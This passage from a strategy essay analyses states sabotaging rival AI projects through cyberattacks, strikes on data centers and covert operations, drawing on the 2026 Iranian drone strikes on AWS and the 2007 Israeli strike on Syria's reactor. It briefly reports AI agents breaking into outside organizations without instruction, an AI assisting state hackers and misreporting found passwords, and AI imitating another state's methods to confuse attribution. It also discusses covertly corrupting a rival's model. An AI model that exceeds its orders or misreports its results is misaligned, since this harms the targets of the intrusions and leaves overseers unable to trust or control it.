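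Hendrycks and colleagues write that some hidden cyberattacks can badly disrupt a project "with minimal diplomatic fallout". This is plausible while the attack stays hidden. A victim that discovered the attack could react more strongly than it would to an openly announced one of the same size, because it would also have to ask what else the attacker had done and for how long.

The victim may not see an openly disruptive cyberattack as a moderate step below missiles, either. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as warning that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A president would be very unlikely to do that over one ruined training run. An attack that blacked out a region to stop a data center would be closer to the kind of attack the review addressed.

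Neither likely outcome of a covert cyberattack is quite what the attacker wants. If the developer blames bugs, it loses time but receives no warning, so its government has no reason to slow down or negotiate. The engineers will fix what they think is the fault, perhaps buy more chips, and try again. They may also build systems that cope better with failures, which will make the next attack less effective.

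If the developer discovers the attack, it will probably receive a more alarming message than the attacker intended. Its engineers cannot trust any model trained after the intruder got in, so they have to find out when that happened. They cannot easily clear a model by testing it, because tests can find faults but cannot prove that there are no others. If the company has used a suspect model to write code or produce training data for the next one, that model becomes suspect too. If the armed forces use the company's models, commanders may have to decide whether to switch them off during a confrontation with the state that may have tampered with them.

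This distrust partly helps the attacker. If the victim threw away several months of models and started again from a trusted checkpoint, the project would be delayed far longer than by the extra breakdowns in the Llama example. But the attacker cannot easily limit the damage afterwards, because the victim would have no reason to believe a claim that only one run was corrupted.

Secretly corrupting a rival's model could cause the danger it was meant to prevent. A state that fears a rival will lose control of a powerful AI might sabotage the rival's project. If the attack made the model less predictable but not weak enough to abandon, the developer might release a system more dangerous than the original. This is an inference that nobody has tested on a frontier model, but it is a reason to prefer attacks that stop a training run over attacks that quietly alter the resulting model.

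### AI on both sides of the attack

AI is changing how quickly states can carry out these attacks and fix the flaws they exploit. In an August 2025 competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, AI systems found and fixed dozens of flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software, taking about 45 minutes on average to produce a fix. That November, the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organizations. The hackers got into only a few of them, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. AI systems became considerably better at hacking during 2026.

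AI helps the attacker mainly by making preparation faster. If AI can find a way into a network and learn how it works in days, a state would no longer have to prepare a precise attack long before a crisis. It could wait for better evidence that a rival's project was dangerous, which would reduce the risk of attacking a harmless one. But leaders who had not planned a severe cyberattack, and had thought less about the consequences, would also be able to launch one.

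AI may also make an attack harder to trace. Wildeford and Delaney warn that an advanced system could imitate another country's coding style and methods. The victim might then retaliate against the wrong state, or accuse the right one and fail to convince anybody. AI agents acting without close supervision might also go beyond their orders. NotPetya spread to Rosneft without any AI, and an agent that could look for its own targets would be even harder to confine to one project.

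AI speeds up defenders too, and a leading AI developer is an unusually strong defender because it has the most capable models and can use them to search its own systems for flaws before releasing those models to anyone else. The state most likely to want to sabotage the leader is one that has fallen behind, so its AI would be weaker than the defender's. It might therefore lose its cyber options just as the project became threatening enough to attack.

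Barnett and Scher of MIRI, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), raise a related doubt about whether repeated sabotage is possible. They suggest that each attack may use up a method and prompt the victim to improve its defenses, until no methods are left. They also worry that governments may not develop ways to sabotage AI projects in time.

The attacker's options may last longer than this, because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to fix every serious flaw and install the fixes everywhere. That includes the control systems of cooling plants and power stations, where operators may be reluctant to shut anything down for an update. Better software also would not stop a trusted employee from helping the attacker, and stolen weights could give a weaker state the leader's own hacking model. A state that relied on MAIM would still have to check continually whether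 its cyberattacks worked, and it could not test them on the real target without revealing them. If it learned during an intelligence recursion that they no longer worked, the next rung on its escalation ladder would be a missile strike.

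## Physical strikes on data centers and their power supply

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that rent out computing power on the largest scale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

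### The Iranian strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel bombed Iran on February 28 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states. Early the next morning, drones hit two AWS facilities in the Emirates directly, and another struck close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. AWS at first reported only that unidentified objects had hit one of its data centers and started a fire.

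The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and in some places the water that put out the fires ruined more equipment. The risk of fire also kept the power off. Two days later, AWS was still waiting for permission to switch it back on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026).

AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three *availability zones*. Each zone has its own power, cooling and network connections, so services can keep running if one zone fails. The UAE region lost two of its three zones and the third had some faults, while the Bahrain region lost one. Amazon designed its regions to survive an accident in one zone, but an enemy can attack several zones.

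Customers lost access to rented servers, file storage and databases. Several large Emirati banks, the ride-hailing company Careem and the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan reported disruptions. But AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* describes the effects as limited and local, whereas earlier software failures at AWS caused outages around the world.

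In April another Iranian attack disrupted a second zone in Bahrain, and the whole region went offline. On July 21, after the war resumed, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished Iranian nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence of the attack. Amazon did not comment, and neither American nor Bahraini officials confirmed the attack. The continuing outage could not confirm it either, because the region had already been down for months.

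On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of the three Emirati zones. It had tried every way it could to recover the customer data left there, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the data is permanently lost. AWS was still working on the other two Emirati zones and said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work to other regions after the March strike, before the second zone failed.

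### How far the case applies to an AI project

The outages lasted more than six months, Delaney's threshold for an effective attack on an AI project. However, the attacks continued after March, so we can't infer how long repairs take from the length of the outages. AWS had little reason to install expensive equipment where another drone might hit it. A government determined to finish an AI project at home, in peacetime, might rebuild much faster.

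The case also provides little evidence about escalation, because Iran and the United States were already at war and the data centers were in other countries. Iran justified the Bahrain strike by saying that AWS hosted American military work there. The case doesn't show how Washington or Beijing would respond if a rival bombed a data center on its own soil in peacetime. Delaney considers kinetic strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects far outside current norms, though he thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. The strikes on Amazon are consistent with this, since Iran attacked commercial computing only after the war had started.

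Threats may delay AI projects too. In April Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI data center in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and other companies. By September the Emirates were revising their plans for AI data centers because of the Iranian attacks, according to a Reuters report cited in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026). The revisions could slow construction of data centers that Iran has not hit.

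### What takes longest to rebuild

Stargate UAE should eventually draw one gigawatt, about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes use. In 2025 Meta announced a site in Louisiana that could grow to five gigawatts, and the local utility won approval to build three gas-fired power plants, mainly to supply it. Sites this large have many buildings, so a few drones like those that hit Amazon's data centers would probably stop only part of a site's computing.

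The following table compares the main parts of such a site. The times are rough estimates based on peacetime construction and delivery times.

| Target | Time to rebuild | Harm to civilians | Effect on the public grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing halls | Several months to two years, or longer if chips are scarce | Deaths among staff and construction workers, loss of other customers' services | A sudden drop in demand |
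| Cooling | Weeks to about a year | Deaths among staff | The same drop, once the chips switch off |
| Substation | Weeks if engineers can repair it or have spares, two years or more for new large transformers | Few people on site, but possible blackouts nearby | Potentially severe if it also serves other customers |
| Dedicated power plant | Months for small turbines, several years for large ones | Deaths among workers, danger from burning fuel | Slight if the plant serves only the data center, otherwise a loss of supply |

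In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI set up a cluster of 100,000 chips in an empty Memphis factory in 122 days. An owner that lost a computing hall in a strike could also look for another building, but it would need replacement chips. Its government could help by giving it priority over other buyers.

Large transformers are harder to replace quickly. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for one. But after gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California in 2013, the utility rerouted power, avoided a major blackout and repaired the substation in less than a month. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in North Carolina cut off power to about 45,000 customers, some for days. An attack on a data center's power supply might thus barely delay the project and still cut off power to the data center's neighbors.

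Even a strike that hit only the computing halls would affect the grid, because power plants have to match supply to demand from moment to moment. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power at once, cutting demand by 1,500 megawatts. Operators kept the grid stable. They could probably cope with the sudden loss of a one-gigawatt site, but losing a five-gigawatt site would be a much bigger shock.

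Striking a site's own power plant might spare the public, but only if the plant is separate from the public grid. The Louisiana plants will belong to a utility and connect to its grid, so destroying them would also take power from ordinary customers. In Ukraine, for example, Russian missiles and drones knocked out about nine gigawatts of generating capacity in the spring of 2024, and much of the country had rolling blackouts that summer.

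### Why the weights may survive

A strike destroys the chips, but the developer may have copied the weights elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a single large drive. To resume training, the developer needs a full checkpoint, which also records how each weight has been changing. A full checkpoint typically takes up about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for this model. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could carry it to another city in about 19 minutes. If the developer made such a copy every day, it would lose at most about a day of training in a strike, plus the time needed to find other chips.

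Not everyone keeps backups at another site. In September 2025, a fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup elsewhere. AI developers also have a reason to keep few copies, since a spy could steal any of them, but having fewer copies may mean losing more in a strike.

If the weights survive, the delay depends mostly on how much of the developer's computing power the attacker destroys. Suppose this power doubles every year and a strike destroys a share s of it. The developer is left with as much as it had some time earlier:

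setback in years = log₂(1/(1 − s))

Destroying a fifth of a developer's chips sets it back about four months, destroying about 29 percent sets it back six months, and destroying half sets it back a year. The gap then narrows as new chips arrive. A developer that lost 29 percent of its chips and then received all the chips it had planned to buy would be less than three months behind its original schedule a year later.

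The formula leaves out some factors that would lengthen the delay, such as the death of key engineers or a training run that needs one very large cluster. It also leaves out remedies that would shorten it, such as renting chips from other companies. Still, it suggests that bombing one site would often cause too short a delay, because the largest developers use several sites. An attacker that wanted a long delay would have to hit many data centers, which the victim would find harder to treat as a limited act.

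In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND propose making such attacks less rewarding by making the "AI ecosystem" more resilient. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks.) They aim to deter conflict and avoid disruption to American progress. They draw on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, such as submarines, which assured each side that some of its missiles would survive a first strike.

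One weakness of the analogy is that a missile that survives a first strike can deter without being fired, because it can be used to retaliate, while an AI project that survives keeps moving toward the system the rival fears. A rival that saw the United States making its project harder to stop might attack before the protections were in place. Delaney adds that protecting AI computing would take time and money, which might let China catch up.

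### Range and air defense

Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centers against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. Since May 2023, Ukraine has used American Patriot systems to shoot down several Kinzhals, which Russia calls hypersonic. But a Kinzhal follows a more predictable path than the newest gliding weapons, so these interceptions do not refute the claim.

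An attacker close to its target can use less advanced weapons. Iran's drones reached Amazon's buildings even though the Emirates had American-made air defenses. A Patriot interceptor costs several million dollars, while an Iranian attack drone costs perhaps a few tens of thousands. AWS protects its data centers with guards, fences and cameras, which AP notes are meant to guard against intruders. Mike Chapple, an information technology professor at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that the facilities are also hard to hide because they are so large.

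Distance protects the continental United States much better than it protects the Gulf. The Marathon Initiative (2023), an American defense think tank, writes that China could once attack the US homeland essentially only with cyberattacks and strategic nuclear weapons. The think tank is now especially worried about physical strikes, including conventional ones. The Pentagon has reported that China may be developing conventional missiles with intercontinental range. It puts the range of the DF-27, which can carry a conventional warhead, at 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers. That would be enough to reach Alaska and Hawaii but not Texas, which is about 10,000 kilometers from northeastern China.

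China's DF-41 and DF-5B missiles can reach Texas, but both carry nuclear warheads. Delaney notes that China seemingly cannot use them for a strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear. American satellites would detect the launch but not what the warhead contained, and the president would have perhaps half an hour to decide how to respond. Delaney thinks this might make China especially reluctant to use such missiles.

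This rung is much easier for the United States, which can attack China with conventional missiles from bombers, ships and submarines in the Pacific. Most discussions of MAIM, however, imagine the United States in the lead and China as the attacker. China would have to consider attacking American-owned data centers closer to home, as Iran did, or reaching American territory covertly. Ukraine showed in June 2025 that drones can be used against distant targets, when it hid them in trucks and attacked air bases deep inside Russia. A covert attack of that kind would blur the otherwise clear kinetic threshold.

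### Moving data centers underground

A state that cannot defend a data center on the surface could bury it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost several times as much. If an ordinary site takes 18 months, a buried one would take 4.5 to 7.5 years. Installing new chips would also be harder, and the project would still be vulnerable to hacking and betrayal by insiders.

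Burying a data center under rock can protect its chips, but the site still needs electricity from outside and has to get rid of its heat. Almost all the power a data center uses ends up as heat, so a buried one-gigawatt site would have to carry about a gigawatt of heat to the surface. Some of the cooling equipment, and probably the power lines, would remain exposed. Attacking them could stop the computing without destroying the chips, which the owner could use again after repairs.

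Burying a facility does not guarantee its safety from American strikes. In June 2025, American bombers dropped their largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant built inside a mountain. An early American intelligence assessment suggested that the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had delayed the program by only months. The Pentagon later estimated up to two years, so even the attacker's own government disagreed about how much time the strikes had gained.

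### A nuclear burst at high altitude

Delaney's most severe option is a nuclear explosion far above the United States, which can damage electronics without causing blast damage on the ground. Its radiation knocks electrons loose in the upper atmosphere, and they give off an intense pulse of radio energy as the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths. A slower effect drives currents through long power lines and can overload transformers. Delaney believes the United States probably could not intercept every weapon if an attacker launched several, and that a few would be enough to cause very widespread damage.

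The United States saw some of these effects in July 1962, when it tested a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometers above the Pacific. Several hundred streetlights went out in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometers away, and radiation left in space disabled several satellites. Modern electronics are more delicate, but experts disagree about how much would fail. A congressional commission warned of a catastrophe lasting a year or more. In 2019 the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute concluded that one burst could black out several states but would probably damage few large transformers. Delaney's estimate that AI development would lose years is therefore plausible but far from certain.

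A high-altitude nuclear burst belongs well above a conventional missile strike on the ladder, even though it kills nobody directly and would halt the same data centers. American officers would see nuclear missiles approaching and could not know that they would explode in space. The damage would also reach hospitals, water systems and food supplies, and probably parts of Canada or Mexico, so the attacker could not plausibly claim that it only wanted to stop an AI project. China would have to break its long-standing pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. The burst would be the first hostile use of a nuclear weapon since 1945, which would leave both governments less room to treat it as a limited act than a conventional strike on one data center would.

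### Planning for strikes on China

In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked the US government to think through attacks on Chinese AI. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote the paper. He considers what the United States and China might do if AGI were imminent or already existed, without predicting when it will arrive.

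Stokes thinks that cyberattacks on a rival's AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He treats physical strikes as the final option and the one with "the most escalation risk", according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He also considers preventive strikes, before China has AGI. American agencies would have to decide which facilities to attack and with what weapons, and weigh the danger of a general war. Stokes acknowledges that bombing would cross a threshold that neither country has crossed with the other.

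The summary of Stokes's report recommends an exercise to test "when and how" Washington might intervene, alongside diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress toward AGI. TechRadar's headline went further, attributing to him a call to bomb Chinese data centers. Wilkins (2026) came closer to his recommendations with the title *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Two of Stokes's findings also weaken the case for a strike. He thinks that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant, and that China's AI community is less focused on it than Silicon Valley is.

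William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, told the South China Morning Post that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. In the same comments, which the blog *Quick Luddite Notes* reproduces, he called it "the height of recklessness" to bomb data centers because of how China might use them later. Stokes had already conceded the risk of war. Hartung's point about future use is harder to answer, because Stokes also allows that AGI might emerge gradually and without outsiders being able to observe it. A president might then have to order a strike without knowing whether China was close to AGI, or whether the targeted data center had anything to do with it.

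Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* responded that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure is "indistinguishable from terrorism". The Chinese Communist Party newspaper pointed to the think tank's close ties to the US government and warned that such ideas could become official policy. It had a political interest in making the proposal sound as threatening as possible. But Chinese officials could still reach a similar conclusion, since Stokes wants the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence would justify an attack.

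For people who want rivals to restrain each other, Delaney suggests preparing war plans for different scenarios, so that leaders who suddenly decide to halt a rival's project have better options. A president without such a plan might choose a larger attack than necessary. But the spying needed to keep the plan up to date could alarm Beijing.

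## Covert, deniable and acknowledged attacks

An attack can be secret in several ways. The victim may not know it was attacked, or may know it was attacked but not by whom. It may also know who attacked it and say nothing in public, so the attack is secret only from everyone else.

| Case | Did the victim know it was an attack? | Did it know the author? | Did anyone say so in public? |
|---|---|---|---|
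| Stuxnet, before its discovery in 2010 | Probably not | No | No |
| Nord Stream gas pipelines, 2022 | Yes | Disputed | Governments called it sabotage, but nobody claimed it |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Yes | Yes, after an investigation | The United States and Britain accused Russia, which denied it |
| Soviet pilots in the Korean War | Yes | Yes | Neither government, for decades |
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | Yes | Yes | Syria complained of an intrusion, and Israel said nothing until 2018 |
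| Iraqi reactor, 1981 | Yes | Yes | Israel, immediately |

A 1948 American directive combined secrecy and deniability in its definition of covert action. The government's role would not be evident, and the government could "plausibly disclaim" the operation if it was uncovered. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, argue that many of the best-known operations never met this standard. The sponsor's role was obvious, but the sponsor would not admit it, which they call "implausible deniability".

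In 1964 British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which nobody could prove that Britain was responsible, from "deniable" ones, in which there might be good evidence of British responsibility but ministers could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. Britain's secret war against Egyptian forces in Yemen was deniable in this sense, even though President Nasser of Egypt knew who was running it.

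The MAIM ladder draws one line between covert and overt sabotage, but a victim might discover an attack, identify the attacker and accuse it publicly at three different times. For example, an AI company's engineers could find that somebody had damaged a training run, an intelligence agency could identify the rival responsible months later, and the president could keep quiet about it for years. A public accusation is the step most likely to force a response, because voters and allies then expect one.

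### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

In late 1950, Soviet pilots began fighting American aircraft over North Korea. American intelligence soon found out, and the CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved and were flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat (Winter-Levy, 2019, *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*). According to Soviet records, their crews shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft. Both countries had nuclear weapons, and neither publicly acknowledged that their airmen were killing each other. The American documents stayed classified for about half a century.

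The political scientist Austin Carson explains this silence in *Secret Wars* (2018). He thinks limited wars can grow because hawks at home demand retaliation that their leaders would rather avoid, or because each side misjudges how far the other means to go. Secrecy reduces both risks. If the public doesn't know that Soviet pilots are shooting down Americans, the president faces less pressure to bomb Soviet airfields. And a rival that hides its intervention signals that it wants to keep the war small. Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*, a review of the book, adds that the victim sends a similar signal when it learns of the intervention and doesn't exploit it for propaganda.

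Carson calls this "collusion", though the two sides rarely discuss it. It works even after journalists have exposed the operation, because a government can more easily ignore a newspaper report than an official boast. Cormac and Aldrich give an example from February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria. They think the crisis was defused partly because nobody officially acknowledged what had happened.

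Carson's theory accounts for 12 of the 16 interventions he studied, according to John Schuessler in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). But Schuessler points out that these were wars the great powers could tolerate losing. He doubts that they would be as discreet in a war over Taiwan, where much more is at stake. The same doubt applies to AI. A state that expects a rival's project to end its independence may start with hidden sabotage, but it will not accept failure just to keep the conflict small. The victim may find it easier to stay silent, at least while it has lost only a few weeks of training.

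In the same roundtable, Jessica Weeks argues that secrecy can also hurt democratic leaders at home, because they may look passive if they hide a conflict and voters may feel deceived if they find out. Carson replies that a president can reassure hawkish legislators in closed briefings. This would work only as long as the legislators kept quiet.

Carson also sees a danger in keeping a rival's secrets. In an interview with E-International Relations (*Austin Carson*), he advises rivals to resist exposing each other but concedes that this makes intervention less risky and may therefore encourage it. A state that sabotaged an AI project and heard no complaint might conclude that it could safely do so again, when the victim might in fact be losing patience.

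### Israel's strike on the Syrian reactor

On September 6, 2007, Israeli jets destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. Israel believed that Syria was building a nuclear reactor there with North Korean help and that the reactor would start operating by the end of the year. The strike is the closest precedent for a state bombing a rival's most sensitive project and then keeping quiet to prevent a war.

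Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the site. In late July, President Bush told Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert that he preferred to go to the UN Security Council. According to Israel Hayom's *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (2018), Olmert replied that Israel would know how to act alone. The Israeli military assumed that Syrian President Assad would respond by firing missiles at large Israeli cities, and began preparing for war.

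Olmert's government tried to give Assad a way to avoid retaliating. Heller (2018) reports in *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* that the pre-mission briefing prohibited attributing the strike to Israel, to reduce the risk of all-out war. Afterwards, Olmert rejected a suggestion that he announce the strike. Bush wrote in his memoir that Olmert wanted "total secrecy" to avoid backing Syria into a corner and forcing Assad to retaliate.

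The plan relied on Assad wanting to keep the reactor secret. He had not declared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so complaining about its destruction would have meant admitting it had existed. Calcalist's *Israel Confirms 2007 Attack on Syrian Nuclear Reactor* reports that Israel expected him to prefer a cover-up, which would also spare him some humiliation. Syria accused Israel of violating its airspace but, as Israel had hoped, gave no details about the target and did not fire back. In 2009 Der Spiegel reported that Olmert had also asked the Turkish prime minister to tell Assad that Israel planned no further attacks and would not publicize this one if Assad didn't.

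In April 2008, American officials publicly described the Syrian reactor and Israel's bombing of it the previous year, and Bush did so in his 2010 memoir. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, according to DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007*. Israeli military censors still made the country's journalists attribute the strike to foreign sources. Israel did not confirm it until March 2018, ten and a half years after the bombing. Assad had still never admitted to building a reactor, according to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Bashar Assad's Deafening Silence*.

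For most of that time, then, only the official silence remained. Syria did not attack after the American disclosure in 2008 either, which suggests that silence mattered most in the first days and weeks, when an Israeli announcement would have put Assad under pressure to respond immediately. By the time the details came out, he had already held off retaliating.

By contrast, Israel immediately claimed its 1981 strike on Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad, and defended it in a letter to the Security Council, which unanimously condemned Israel. After the 2007 strike on Syria's reactor, the council held no debate and few states protested. *The Al-Kibar Strike* (Chachko, 2018) gives several possible reasons for the difference besides Israel's silence. For instance, Iraq had declared its reactor to inspectors, whereas Syria had hidden its own and broken its treaty obligations.

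The comparison also weakens the case for silence. Iraq did not retaliate in 1981, even though Israel had boasted of the strike. Iraq was already at war with Iran and poorly placed to take on another enemy. Syria was much weaker than Israel, so Assad might also have held back in 2007 even if Olmert had announced the attack. Silence made it easier for him not to retaliate, but nobody can show that it prevented a war.

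An attack on an AI project would usually be harder for the victim to cover up than Israel's 2007 strike on Syria's secret reactor. Assad could pretend that he had lost an ordinary military building because Syria had never acknowledged the reactor. The locations of the largest commercial data centers are well known, and their owners would have to explain what had happened. A government with a hidden AI project could more easily do what Assad did. Rivals might also fear a hidden project more than a public one, so the attacks that victims could most easily ignore might be among the most likely.

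### Teaching a lesson in secret

Silence about an attack makes it easier for the victim not to retaliate, but it also makes the attack a weaker warning to others. Israel had wanted the United States to bomb the Syrian reactor partly because a US strike would have sent Iran a clear message. Cormac and Aldrich argue that Israel's own strike could deter Iran only if Israel's denials were implausible, since Iranian leaders had to be able to work out who had done it and why.

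Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, writes that deterring AI projects requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat. If a developer and its government discover sabotage and keep it secret, they may become more cautious, but a third country planning its own project won't know about it. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis watched, the United States and China covertly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. He cautions that he has seen only a few such games.

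Open threats are easier to believe because leaders who don't carry them out lose credibility at home and abroad. Political scientists call making such threats "tying hands". Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) discusses American officials who publicized plans to retaliate in cyberspace if Russia interfered in an election. The article warns that this commitment can also feed an escalatory spiral. A president who has promised to respond may have to do so even when he would rather let the matter drop.

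Carson and his fellow political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* that a state can show its resolve through covert action, without any public announcement. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, sets out their three reasons why the other side might believe the signal. Covert action uses up money and equipment that the state can't recover, risks provoking the other side to escalate, and exposes leaders to trouble at home if the operation is unpopular and becomes public. In Angola in the 1970s, for example, both superpowers sent secret aid and judged each other's commitment by how much that aid grew or shrank.

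These signals work only if the other side notices the operation and understands it, which doesn't always happen. When British special forces raided Indonesian territory in the 1960s, communication within the Indonesian army was so poor that the raids didn't deter as the British had hoped. Carson and Yarhi-Milo add that the state should appear unable to act more openly, because observers will then compare its covert action with doing nothing, and the state will look determined. If an open attack seemed just as feasible, the covert one might look timid.

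O'Rourke doubts that observers can tell the difference so easily. Covert action usually costs less and carries fewer risks than open intervention, so it could equally signal that the state doesn't care enough to do more. She found that during the Cold War the United States tried to change foreign governments covertly 66 times and overtly 6 times. In most of the covert cases, it didn't invade because the stakes were too low to justify sending troops. She also asks whether covert action can show that a state is willing to do anything beyond covert action.

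On an escalation ladder, the victim is supposed to fear the next rung. A sabotaged training run shows that the attacker can sabotage training runs and is willing to try, but it is much weaker evidence that the attacker would launch missiles. Both sides know how dangerous it would be to bomb a nuclear power's data center. That danger would make sabotage look bold compared with doing nothing, but it also gives the victim a reason to think that the attacker will never go further. To convince the victim otherwise, the attacker would probably have to tell it so, at least in private.

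### Whether sabotage needs a known author

Wildeford and Delaney list clear attribution as one of the seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. A state that launches missiles at a rival can expect the rival to know where they came from and to fire back. It is harder to be sure who sabotaged an AI project, which Wildeford and Delaney think makes MAIM less stable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, so the victim must know whom to punish. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a project because it considers the project dangerous, whether or not anybody has attacked first. The developer can be deterred without knowing who is responsible. If it believes there is an 80 percent chance that somebody will wreck a project costing tens of billions of dollars, it has good reason not to start.

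The prospect of failure can discourage a developer whoever causes it, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use early attacks to communicate "rising discomfort" and tell the rival that it has crossed a line. That requires the victim to know who objects and what would satisfy them. If only the United States and China could plausibly have carried out an attack, each would suspect the other and probably be right. But Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to alarm even a state's allies, and they mention Russia as another possible attacker. An American government that wrongly blamed Beijing might offer China concessions that didn't stop the sabotage, or retaliate against a country that wasn't responsible.

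Uncertainty about who carried out an attack also makes sabotage more tempting. A state that expects to escape blame has less to lose from attacking, which makes its threats against dangerous projects more believable but also gives it less reason to avoid attacking a harmless project by mistake. Uncertain attribution may therefore help MAIM stop AI projects but make it less effective at keeping the peace.

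### What companies can keep quiet

The Soviet Union and the United States could hide an air war because they controlled what the soldiers and officials who fought it said. In an AI conflict, the victim would often be a company, and several groups of people could reveal the attack.

A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 required publicly traded companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material (important to investors). The attorney general could delay a report that would endanger national security or public safety, so Washington could keep an attack quiet for a while. A developer that lost five days of training might decide that the loss was too small to report, but it could hardly say that about losing its main model. The lawyers making that judgment would be thinking about investors and would have no particular reason to consider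 how an announcement might affect a crisis with China.

Other attacks would be hard to hide because customers would notice the disruption. When drones hit Amazon's data centers in March 2026, banks and their clients noticed almost immediately. A cyberattack that took a popular AI service offline would be just as visible, although customers couldn't tell it from an ordinary fault. An attack on a training run would be much easier to hide, since nobody outside the company is using the unfinished model.

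Staff may also talk. Employees of AI companies have already told outsiders about suspected Chinese theft of model weights. An engineer who thought the company was covering up foreign sabotage might go to a journalist, and a president who had hoped to ignore the attack would then have to explain why he had not responded. Winter-Levy thinks Carson pays too little attention to how technology has made covert operations easier to expose. He cites Bellingcat, a group of private researchers who apparently identified the Russian agents sent to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018.

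China can probably keep attacks on its AI projects secret better than the United States can, because its government has more control over companies and the press. If each country sabotaged the other's projects, Americans might hear mostly about Chinese attacks. American leaders would then face public demands to retaliate, while Chinese leaders could choose not to respond to similar attacks. This gives Beijing a reason to be careful about attacking American companies, but it could also lead Americans to think that their country was the only victim.

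### Intrusions that no state ordered

Wildeford and Delaney warned in 2025 that AI systems might themselves become attackers, perhaps as a swarm with no clear operator. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organizations, although nobody had instructed them to. A company that finds an intruder in its network can therefore no longer assume that a person or government sent it.

AI agents that can launch attacks without orders make attribution harder, even when the technical evidence is good. Suppose investigators at a Chinese AI company correctly traced an intrusion to an American developer's servers. They might still wrongly conclude that someone had ordered it, when the developer's agent had acted without anybody's knowledge. Beijing would have to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or the first step of a campaign. A government that had ordered the attack could also falsely blame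 a runaway agent.

If an American developer's AI agent broke into a Chinese company's systems on its own, silence would probably make the incident worse. Olmert could say nothing after Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 because Assad knew what Israel had wanted and that it had succeeded. The Chinese company would have no way to know that nobody had intended the intrusion. The developer could help by quickly admitting it and handing over records of what the agent did. But the company would have to trust records supplied by an American competitor, which might be reluctant to share them because they could reveal how its best models work.

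## AI computing shared with military and nuclear command systems

A victim may know who attacked it but misjudge the attack's purpose, particularly if the damaged site also served its armed forces. *Entanglement* means that civilian, conventional military and nuclear functions depend on the same systems, so an attack on one threatens the others. A missile meant for an AI data center could look like the start of a campaign against the victim's army, or even its nuclear weapons.

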